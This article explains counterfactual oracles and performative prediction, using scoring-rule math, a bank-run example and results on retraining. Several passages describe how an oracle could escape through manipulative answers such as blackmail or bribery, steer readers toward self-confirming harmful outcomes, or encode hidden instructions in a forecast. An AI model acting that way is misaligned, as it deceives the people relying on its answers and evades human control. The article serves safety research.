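# Counterfactual oracles: predictors trained to ignore the effect of their own predictions

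## Oracles, scores and predictions that change outcomes

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed type of AI system that answers questions about the future and earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, presented the design as a way to get useful forecasts from a very capable AI without rewarding it for steering the people who read them. The underlying problem is older than AI. People act on public forecasts, and their actions can bring about or prevent the predicted outcome. A forecaster rewarded for being right may therefore gain by choosing an answer for its effects.

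### A machine that only answers

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the term. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea a long early treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They see no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they worry that a system well beyond it could push the future towards its goals even if those goals were flawed. Making such a system safe in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. Building an oracle is a smaller problem because the machine only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers.

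Bostrom also made a more tactical argument for oracles in *Re: Passive AI*, a post to an early mailing list. A wise user could ask an oracle questions whose answers make the later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably otherwise have built a world-transforming AI directly. It may also be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly world-transforming AI. This argument favors an oracle over building a world-transforming AI directly, but doesn't establish how likely an oracle is to turn out well.

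Armstrong and Sandberg's caution about the idea continues in the later work. Even if engineers seal the machine off perfectly, Armstrong and O'Rourke write, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". They list manipulative answers, such as blackmail, bribery and feigned benevolence, along with answers that look harmless but have consequences that end in the machine's release. In their very simple model, the oracle picks one output from a long list, and at least one output on the list leads to escape. Escape carries the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks an output that leads to it.

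This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. They assume the worst on purpose, because nobody knows how powerful such systems could become or how easily they could fool people, and a design that holds up in the hardest case should hold up in easier ones. Even if the escape story is far-fetched, a milder version of the problem requires only a forecast, readers who respond to it, and a reward for accuracy. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, still treats this version as a complication for current proposals to build AI systems that predict and never act.

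### Paying for honest probabilities

In the simple case where scoring works as intended, a forecaster, human or machine, faces a question with n possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. It believes that outcome i has probability q_i, and it reports a probability p_i for each. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a score S(p, i). Its expected score under its own beliefs is S(p, q).

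A poorly chosen score can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster that believes rain has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 100% would raise its expected score to 0.70.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. It is a reward for forecasts that is highest, in expectation, when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, whose notation is convenient here, work with two standard examples. One is the quadratic score, which takes twice the naive payment and subtracts a charge for confident reports:

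S(p, i) = 2p_i − |p|², and so, in expectation, S(p, q) = 2p·q − |p|².

Here |p|² is the sum of the squared probabilities, and p·q is the sum of the products p_i q_i. Adding and subtracting |q|² turns the expected score into something easier to read:

S(p, q) = |q|² − |p − q|².

The report p appears only in the second term, the squared distance between p and the forecaster's belief q. This distance is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly, which gives it |q|². In the rain example, the honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A report of 100% now has an expected score of 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40, and a report of 50% has one of 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50.

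The logarithmic score is log p_i, where p_i is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster that believes q but reports p has an expected score equal to the sum of q_i log p_i. This falls short of the expected score for honest reporting by the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), which is zero only when p = q, so this rule is also strictly proper. It penalizes false certainty severely. A forecaster that reports 100% when it believes 70% sees a 30% chance of a score of minus infinity. It is also the rule closest to practice, because developers train large language models by minimizing its negative, the cross-entropy loss.

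When the answer is a number, such as a company's profit, the same method works with squared error. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an answer o about a quantity F the reward −(F − o)², so the oracle maximises its expected reward by reporting the expected value of F.

All of these results assume that q stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. That assumption is safe enough for rain, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

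### When the forecast moves the outcome

Depositors, voters and drivers do read the forecast. To model this, Oesterheld and colleagues let the forecaster's belief about the outcome, q, depend on the forecast, p, so that q = f(p). For a question with two outcomes, p can be the announced probability that the event happens, and the reaction function f gives the probability that it happens after that announcement. This function averages over anything else the forecaster is unsure of, such as how many people will see the forecast or what else is in the news that day. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f but the people who set the score do not, which is roughly the situation people would be in with a very capable oracle.

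Machine-learning researchers call forecasting under these conditions performative prediction. Rain is the special case where f is flat. Otherwise the expected quadratic score becomes

|f(p)|² − |p − f(p)|²,

where f(p) inside the bars means the whole list of outcome probabilities, and now the report moves both terms. The argument for honesty relied on the first term being out of the forecaster's reach.

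When a prediction can change the outcome, the definition of an honest answer has to change too. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p of a jam on the main road into town, and the chance of a jam then becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, because more drivers stay away when the announced probability is higher. Announcing 80% makes the chance 32%, and announcing 0% makes it 80%, so both forecasts are wrong. Announcing 50% makes the chance exactly 50%, so that forecast is correct. A prediction that is still correct after publication, meaning f(p) = p, is called a self-confirming prediction or fixed point.

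The term "self-confirming prediction" is a little wider than the everyday "self-fulfilling prophecy", which the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, recounts that he meant a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. A self-confirming prediction need not start out false, and its readers need not act in ways that make it more likely to come true. In the example, drivers respond to every forecast of a jam by making one less likely, yet the 50% forecast is still correct.

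For a while, serious people doubted that such an answer must always exist. In his 1928 work on economic forecasting, Oskar Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that, so Holmes should ride to Dover after all, and so on. Morgenstern drew pessimistic conclusions about economic prediction in general.

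Two papers from 1954 showed that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction function is continuous and the quantities involved are bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed this for the market for a commodity, and Herbert Simon showed it for election polls. Heitzig reads both papers as answers to Morgenstern, while Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads them as answers to the literature that began with Merton.

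When the prediction is a single probability p and f is continuous, f(p) = p for at least one value of p. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because f(0) is a probability and can't be negative. It is at most zero at p = 1, because f(1) can't exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. For more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

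Without continuity, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose that every driver switches to the back roads once the announced chance of a jam reaches 50%, so that the true chance is 80% if the announcement is below 50% and 10% otherwise. Then no announcement is correct. Real drivers have different thresholds, so a crowd of them smooths out the jump. A single large reader with a cut-off rule, such as a central bank, would not smooth it out, so the continuity assumption looks much weaker in that case.

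The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function to do so, including how far people believe the forecast, and each level of belief gives a different answer. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) examines the question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A superhuman oracle might overcome the first problem by knowing the reaction function very well, but that knowledge would not help where no correct prediction exists.

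The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several, and this is the limit that matters most for oracles. The traffic example has exactly one, because its f slopes downwards and the line f(p) = p slopes upwards. There is also only one if f damps every change in the forecast, so that moving p by some amount always moves f(p) by less than a fixed fraction of that amount (Banach's theorem). Several fixed points can arise when readers amplify the forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same, and gives a bank run as an example of a crowd of trackers.

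### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Merton had used a bank run too, as his parable of a belief that makes itself true. Oesterheld and colleagues turn it into a forecasting problem. A newspaper's AI announces the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability that a run then happens is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

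This curve was not fitted to actual banks, but it is simple enough to check by hand. The forecast is self-confirming when f(p) = p, which requires the product of the three brackets to be zero. This happens only at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Between those points the product does not change sign, so it is easy to see whether readers' reactions push the probability above or below the forecast.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability that a run then happens |
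|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Higher forecasts lead to more withdrawals. The curve dips very slightly between 0% and 0.7%, although Oesterheld and colleagues call it monotonic, but the dip doesn't affect the argument. When the newspaper prints a forecast of 0%, the chance of a run is still 8.1%. The function f doesn't give the chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast.

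The fixed point at 60% is unstable, unlike those at 10% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. Correcting the forecast to 47.6% calms people a little further, and enough repeated corrections bring it down to 10%. Starting from 70%, the same procedure raises the forecast to 90%. The forecast stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is at or near a fixed point, because readers can rely on a reported probability when deciding what to do if it is close to the real one. By that standard, the newspaper's AI has three perfectly honest answers. If the paper prints 10%, the bank will probably be fine, and if it prints 90%, the bank almost certainly faces a run, yet each of the three forecasts would match the real probability once published. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one over another. Which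 of the three would a predictor report if it maximised its expected score?

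## Why an accurate predictor would choose among self-confirming answers

A forecaster that influences the outcome has an expected quadratic score of S(p, f(p)) = |f(p)|² − |p − f(p)|², where p is its announced forecast and f(p) is the actual probability distribution over outcomes once p is announced. It can raise this score in two ways. It can reduce the error term, |p − f(p)|², by making its announcement more accurate, or it can increase the predictability term, |f(p)|², by announcing something that makes the outcome less uncertain. With two outcomes, the predictability term is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain.

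### Scoring the bank run

At a fixed point, the error term is zero, so the score depends only on how predictable the outcome is. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.52. A predictor that had to pick one of these three self-confirming answers would therefore never announce 60%. Its score would give it no reason to prefer the calm bank at 10% to the failing bank at 90%, although the difference would presumably matter to depositors.

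But the predictor doesn't have to pick a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give the reaction function for this example but no scores, so the scores below are calculated here by substituting that function into the identity above.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability that a run then happens | Predictability term | Error term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
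| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.866 | 0.001 | 0.865 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The predictor scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. This is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of escaping, but the error lowers the score by only 0.006. The announcement also pushes the chance of a run from 90% to 94.6%, which adds 0.078 to the predictability term. The gain is much larger than the penalty because the error term squares a small number, while predictability grows roughly in proportion to the shift. Near a fixed point, a slight exaggeration therefore carries almost no penalty.

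Exaggeration also improves the score at the calm end, where a report of about 3% scores better than the honest 10%. The panic report scores best overall only because readers' reactions leave less doubt about the outcome at the top of the curve (5.4%) than at the bottom (8.1%). With a slightly different curve, the calm report would have scored best. The score doesn't measure how the depositors fare in either case.

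Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%. Its expected score is −0.252, compared with −0.325 for an honest report of 10% or 90%. Because the rule penalizes false certainty severely, the predictor stays below 100% and exaggerates less, but the newspaper still prints a forecast that helps bring down the bank.

A seemingly harmless change to the scoring rule can also break the tie between 10% and 90%. Let y be 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, −(p − y)², is a rescaled version of the quadratic score. Suppose that someone adds a bonus of one point whenever the run happens. The rule stays strictly proper, and in ordinary forecasting the bonus gives the forecaster no reason to change its forecast, because the forecaster can't affect y. But when the forecast does affect y, the bonus rewards the forecaster for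 making a run more likely. An honest forecaster facing a true probability q now expects q² points, so the expected score is 0.81 at the 90% fixed point and 0.01 at the 10% one.

### Does honesty ever maximize the score?

A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when we account for its own influence on the outcome. In the bank run, no fixed point is performatively optimal. To see how far this generalizes, we can use G(q), the expected score of an honest forecaster when the outcome probabilities are q. For the quadratic score, G(q) is |q|². By a standard theorem, every strictly proper scoring rule has a strictly convex G. This means that G at any mixture of two different forecasts is lower than the same mixture of their G values.

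If a rule rewards honesty about the weather, its G can't be flat, so the rule can't give all honest answers the same score. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to show that a fixed point lying between other fixed points never scores best among them. With two outcomes, the best-scoring honest answer is always either the highest or the lowest available probability. Which of the two scores best depends on the rule, as the bonus for bank runs illustrates.

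The trouble can arise even when there is only one fixed point (their Proposition 1). For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly inside the range, some reaction function damps every change in the forecast and has only that fixed point, yet makes another report score higher than the fixed point.

The proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ scores higher than the chosen fixed point p\*. Changing f to f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp\*, for a small positive α, moves every outcome slightly towards p\* and leaves p\* as the only fixed point. The score for announcing p′ changes continuously with α, so if α is small enough, p′ still scores higher than p\*.

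For example, suppose p\* = 60% and α = 0.1, so f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only honest report is 60%, which earns 0.52 under the quadratic score, close to the lowest score the predictor could get. Announcing 100% makes the event 96% likely and earns 0.92. Even announcing 0%, which makes the event 6% likely, earns 0.88.

Proposition 1 shows only that such cases exist. To see how common they are, it helps to ask when a report strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal. For a single probability p, any smooth proper rule has the form

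S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome, G′(p) how much a more extreme outcome raises the score, and G″(p) how heavily the rule penalizes misreporting. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if G′ is zero there, which for the quadratic and logarithmic scores happens only at 50%.

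The traffic service from the previous section is such a case. Its reaction function, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, has its fixed point at exactly 50%, which is also the highest-scoring report. On a slightly busier road, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, the fixed point moves to 56.25%, but the best report is 54.5%, after which the chance of a jam is 57.3%. Understating the risk draws more drivers onto the road and makes a jam slightly easier to predict. The service gains only about a thousandth of a point from this dishonest report.

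Theorem 2 of the same paper generalizes this point. It assumes that the reaction function is drawn at random from a smooth family, such as a Gaussian process, with no special weight on any particular value or slope. Under that assumption, there is zero probability that any forecast strictly inside the range is both correct and optimal. But the result doesn't cover ordinary weather forecasting, because the smoothness assumption gives no weight to reaction functions that are exactly flat. The theorem also allows the optimal forecast to be off by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so the size of the error matters more than its existence.

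### How large the errors get

Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error of a performatively optimal report by

|p − f(p)| ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

L_f is the most the outcome probabilities can change per unit of change in the forecast. L_G is the steepest slope of G, which limits how much the predictor can gain from a more predictable world. γ is the smallest curvature of G, which sets the minimum penalty for any misreport. Influence and the reward for predictability increase the error, and the penalty for being wrong reduces it.

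For a two-outcome question under the quadratic score, the error in the probability of a single outcome is at most half of L_f. If a change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by at most a fifth as much, the error is at most 10 percentage points. For the logarithmic score, L_G is infinite, but comparing slope and curvature at each point gives a bound of about 0.22 L_f, less than half as large. This is a modest argument for the logarithmic score, which developers already use.

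These bounds describe the worst case, which can occur. If f has slope 0.25 and its fixed point at 83.3%, the quadratic score is highest when the predictor announces 100%. The event then has a probability of 87.5%, so the error is 12.5 points, exactly the bound. For the bank run, L_f is about 1.245, so the bound is 62 points, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error there is 5.4 points.

A forecast can also have a large effect on the event even when its error is small. In the example with f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06, the announcement of 100% is only 4 points off, but it raises the event's probability to 96%, 36 points above the 60% that an honest forecast would have produced. An auditor who checked only the predictor's track record would find it very accurate. The paper's bound on the distance between the optimal report and the fixed point has 1 − L_f in the denominator, so it becomes useless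 as L_f approaches 1. Proposition 3 shows that no better bound is available, because for any strictly proper scoring rule the distance can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to estimate typical errors. With two outcomes and linear reaction functions, the worst errors matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at higher slopes, partly because f gets close to the line on which every forecast comes true. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and computed the optimal report for 948 of them, dropping the rest because the computation took more than two minutes. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. These distances combine the errors in all five probabilities. For instance, the distance would be 0.076 if only two of the probabilities were wrong, each by about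 5 percentage points. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

The paper concludes that errors above 5–10% are common in this toy setting. That is fair, but errors this large may not be common elsewhere, because the random reaction functions give the predictor a great deal of influence and were not fitted to any actual readership. The way the error bound scales with L_f also applies outside the toy setting, so an oracle will misreport very little if its readers barely respond to it.

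Keeping readers unresponsive would make an oracle less useful, though, because people consult it to inform what they do, as Heitzig points out. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people adjust to machine predictions even when those predictions contain no information. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 participants repeatedly chose to take either one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because participants moved towards the prediction. When it always predicted one box, accuracy stayed roughly level. The result shows influence in at least one laboratory task, but it doesn't provide an estimate of L_f for a newspaper or a central bank.

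### Would a better score fix this?

For questions with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can shrink the error. The error depends on the ratio G′/G″, so the designer needs a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. With the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every p, and the error can't exceed L_f/K. A designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can then make the error as small as they like by raising K.

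The drawback is that the incentives vary enormously across the range of reports. Suppose that L_f is 1 and the designer wants reports accurate to within one percentage point, which requires K = 100. The penalty for a given small misreport is then about 17 million times larger near 67% than near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues say this would mean paying a human expert millions of dollars in one part of the range and a few cents in another. A model trained on such a score might well predict poorly whenever the answer lies near 50%. Their Theorem 6 shows that any proper rule that forces accurate reports in this way, not only the exponential one, must have stakes that vary exponentially, even within the range from 25% to 75%.

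The exponential rule doesn't deal with the choice among fixed points either. Its G rises with p, so in the bank run the best report is just above 90%, and the newspaper would always get an almost perfectly honest forecast of the panic.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even approximate honesty. Theorem 7 shows that, for any given amount of influence, there is an error that no such rule can rule out, and for weak influence this error shrinks only in proportion to L_f. The extra outcomes matter because the report can be wrong in one direction while it shifts the outcome probabilities in another, which is impossible with two outcomes because the forecasts all lie on one line. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and lines can be drawn joining forecasts with the same G, like contour lines on a map. These lines have to fit around the middle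 of the triangle, so somewhere they bend only gently. Along such a stretch, the predictor loses little expected score by shifting its report sideways. If readers respond to that shift by making the outcome more predictable, the predictor gains more than it loses.

This result rules out the simple version of the reply for most questions worth asking an oracle, because they have more than two possible answers. It applies to scores computed from one report and one outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) looked for ways around it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

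One alternative is to ask how likely an event is under each response people might make. If the forecast affects the event only through that response, every such question has a fixed correct answer. But the usual scoring rules can still reward a false forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under option A and a 25% chance under option B, and a decision-maker picks whichever option has the higher forecast. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the decision-maker picks A, and the predictor's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it instead reports 20% for A, the decision-maker picks B, and the accurate 25% forecast for B has an expected score of about −0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested. The predictor again gains by steering people to the more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general for ordinary scoring rules.

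Their alternative is to pay for the error term alone. That is difficult with one observation, because a single squared miss mixes error with bad luck. With two independent observations y₁ and y₂, both made after the same published forecast p, the cross-product

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an expected value of exactly (p − f(p))². The luck averages out and the predictability term disappears. This is their estimator for the Brier score in its smallest case, and charging the forecaster this amount makes every correct forecast optimal, provided that a correct forecast exists.

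This method could be practical for a hospital that issues the same risk estimate to many similar patients. But a particular bank either has a run on a particular day or doesn't, so there is only one observation. The method also gives the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% the same score, so the predictor no longer has a reason to favor the extreme ones, but it has no reason to avoid them either.

### When the only accurate answer is a bad one

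A score that rewarded only accuracy would still lead the predictor to a fixed point, and Armstrong has argued that fixed points can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a rich donor will give up to £2,000,000 to a charity and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict the amount. Whatever figure it names, he tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than that figure.

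The only accurate prediction is zero, in which case the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead always gave £1 more than predicted, up to his maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be that maximum. Neither answer depends on the original £1,000,000 or on the size of the donor's adjustment, which could be a penny instead of a pound. In the first case, if the donor could also impose fines, the amount could fall below zero and the accurate prediction would be lower still. Even a very slight reaction to the forecast, if it occurs all along the range, moves the self-confirming prediction to the end of the range.

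Accepting predictions that are merely close makes more answers acceptable without bringing any of them closer to what would have happened had nobody predicted anything. If anything within £1 counts as correct, every figure from zero to £2,000,000 passes. Their average is £1,000,000, the amount on the original cheque, but this is a coincidence because Armstrong could have put any other sum on the cheque without changing which predictions pass.

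"Arbitrarily bad" describes what is possible, but Armstrong doubts that donors behave like this. Several people deliberate over real donations, and the amounts don't follow forecasts exactly. Where forecasts do confirm themselves, as in politics, the situation was often already close to changing. He worries more about forecasts that give people a new idea.

Suppose the owner of a company worth $1 million that makes $100,000 a year asks a very capable AI to predict next year's profit. The AI answers zero. The owner concludes that it has foreseen some disaster and closes the business, so the profit is zero. If the AI had answered $10 million, the owner might have looked for the one very risky project that could return that much, cancelled everything else to fund it, and perhaps succeeded. Both forecasts could be self-confirming, and the owner would learn little from either about how the company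 would have done without a forecast.

The two-term analysis adds to Armstrong's argument by splitting the expected squared error of a numerical forecast into the variance of the outcome and the square of the gap between the forecast and the average outcome. A business that carries on has uncertain profits, so even a perfect forecast of the average has some expected loss from the variance. A closed business makes exactly zero, so a forecast of zero has no loss. Among self-confirming answers, the one that shuts the company therefore gets the best score, and a predictor could choose it without any intent to harm.

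Armstrong's most extreme case is an AI that predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits, taken one or two at a time and read as positions in the alphabet, spell SUPERINT, a suggestion to build a superintelligence that would then deliver exactly that profit. The scenario seems unlikely, but it shows that a number can carry instructions, and that a search for self-confirming answers doesn't distinguish between a number that comes true because of the information it gives and one that comes true because of a message encoded in it.

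The argument is weakest in assuming that a predictor could find such answers. If a system extends patterns in past data, and that data contains no examples of coded profit forecasts, nothing would lead the system to produce one. Armstrong accepts this for simple predictors without a good model of the world. A system that has only ever issued ordinary stock-market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one.

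He replies that the skill could build up gradually. Ordinary forecasts already change behavior a little, and a predictor that keeps learning from results will come to favor the ones that confirm themselves best. Predicting zero profit, which leads the shareholders to close the company and makes the forecast true, could become a standard move. By the time the system can predict its readers' reactions well, the exotic answers would extend what it was already doing.

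The gradual story is plausible for ordinary moves, since people in the box experiment drifted towards even an arbitrary prediction. Extending it to exotic moves is conjecture. Exotic answers would have to confirm themselves at least as well as ordinary ones, and the predictor would have to model people well enough to find them. Armstrong says the first condition is very hard to judge. The bank run example requires neither condition, because its damaging answer is an ordinary forecast that any competent predictor would consider.

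### The assumption underneath

All of these results about misreporting, from the bank run to Theorem 7, describe a predictor that chooses its report to maximize its score, taking its own influence into account. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setup, the forecaster picks the p that maximizes S(p, f(p)). A predictor could try to do this but misjudge its readers, and so steer badly. It could also work on a different problem, adjusting its forecast to fit the outcomes while treating those outcomes as unaffected by the forecast. Such a predictor could still settle on a harmful fixed point, but not because that point gives it a higher score.

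The score alone doesn't determine which kind of predictor a developer gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test to tell them apart. The tester tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks about something complicated in their future, such as which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. A model that takes its own influence into account should lean towards simple experiments with easily predicted results only when told that people will try to follow its answer.

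## Which ways of training reward a predictor for its influence

The newspaper's AI from the bank-run example could learn from its record in two ways. Suppose it announces a 55% chance of a run, and the true chance is then 53.8%. It could lower its next forecast a little, because 55% was slightly too high. Or it could try forecasts on either side of 55%, find that the higher ones earn better scores, and keep raising its forecast. The first method takes the 53.8% as given, so only the second rewards the AI for influencing the chance of a run.

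The slope of the expected score separates the two. In terms of G, the expected score of an honest forecaster, the slope is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The first term moves the forecast towards the true probability, f(p). The second is the reward for influence, and for the quadratic score it moves the forecast in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable. At a forecast of 55%, the first term is −0.047 and the second is +0.249. So from there, a learner that follows the whole slope climbs to 100%, while one that follows only the first term falls to 10%.

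### Performatively optimal and performatively stable

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard definitions for these two end points. In one of its examples, a lender predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be its loss on a data point Z. A model is performatively optimal if θ minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ). Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, so a model can achieve a low loss by producing data that are easy to predict.

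A model with parameters θ\* is performatively stable if θ\* minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ\*), the distribution that results from deploying that model. This distribution is held fixed while θ varies, so the criterion doesn't reward the model for its influence on the data. Retraining a stable model on the data its deployment produced returns the same model.

A forecast p is stable if no other report would score better against the outcome probabilities f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the bank run, none of these forecasts is optimal.

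The stable and optimal forecasts also differ in milder cases. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast p. With illustrative numbers, that chance is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). If the forecast had no influence, the right answer would be 70%. The stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right once published. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, although the chance of heads is then only 76.7%.

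Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if small changes to the model make only small changes to the data and the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. This is reassuring for a lender with modest influence, but much less so in the bank run, where 10% is a stable forecast and the optimum is 90 percentage points away.

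### Drifting into a bank run

Stable points matter because a common procedure leads to them. A developer fits a model to the latest data, deploys it, collects new data, and fits it again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization, and most practitioners would call it retraining. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for an outcome with probability f(p) is f(p), so each round of retraining replaces p with f(p).

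| Rounds of retraining | Newspaper that starts at 50% | Newspaper that starts at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

The slope of f at each fixed point explains the pattern. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each round of retraining near there removes about three-fifths of the remaining gap. At 90% it is 0.64, so the gap closes more slowly. At 60% it is 1.225, so any small departure grows by more than a fifth each round.

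The starting point alone determines which forecast the newspaper ends up printing, even though the procedure rewards neither a bank run nor a predictable outcome. The 15-point difference between the two starting points could come from an old data set or a default setting that nobody thought about.

Drift is still preferable to score maximization. Unlike a score maximizer, a drifting predictor ends at an honest forecast here, and its developer can influence which one by choosing where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues add that people could ask such a predictor only questions that have a single, safe fixed point. However, the developer usually doesn't know enough about f to identify those questions.

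Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose drivers respond to traffic forecasts so strongly that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 80% makes the chance of a jam 20%, the next forecast of 20% makes it 80%, and the service alternates between the two forever, although 50% would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a fixed fraction each round, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge at all. For forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues give the corresponding condition that any change in p changes f(p) by a smaller amount.

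Smaller corrections help in the traffic case. If the service moves its forecast only a quarter of the way to the observed rate each time, the forecast goes from 80% to 65%, then 57.5%, then 53.8%, and continues towards 50%. This resembles repeated gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, where each round changes the model slightly instead of refitting it.

Whether gradient training rewards a predictor for its influence depends on whether the program differentiates the score before or after averaging over outcomes. Ordinary supervised learning differentiates first. It takes the outcomes that followed a forecast p, calculates how the score for each would change if p were slightly different, and averages the results. Each outcome stays fixed during this calculation, so the average contains only the first term of the slope, which is the direct effect of p on the score. If the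 program averaged first, with the outcomes' probabilities still depending on p, and then differentiated, it would also get the second term, which is the effect p has on the score by changing those probabilities.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that small steps of the first kind settle at a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence there is weak enough. With two outcomes, a slope of f between −1 and 1 at that point is enough. The forecasts of 10% and 90% meet this condition, but 60% doesn't.

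They also describe the difference as a game. One player picks a forecast p, and another picks q to match the outcome probabilities f(p). If both move at once, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it picks the performatively optimal forecast.

Their remaining results cover no-regret learning and prediction markets. Regret is the score a forecaster lost by not using a better alternative. In their setting, a forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does. They contrast this with earlier work, in which no-regret learners converge to performatively optimal predictions. A "no regret" guarantee is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the alternative predictions were allowed to change the outcome.

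In a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point, because no trader can profitably move the price far enough to change the event. A dominant trader could, and would be in much the same position as the newspaper's AI.

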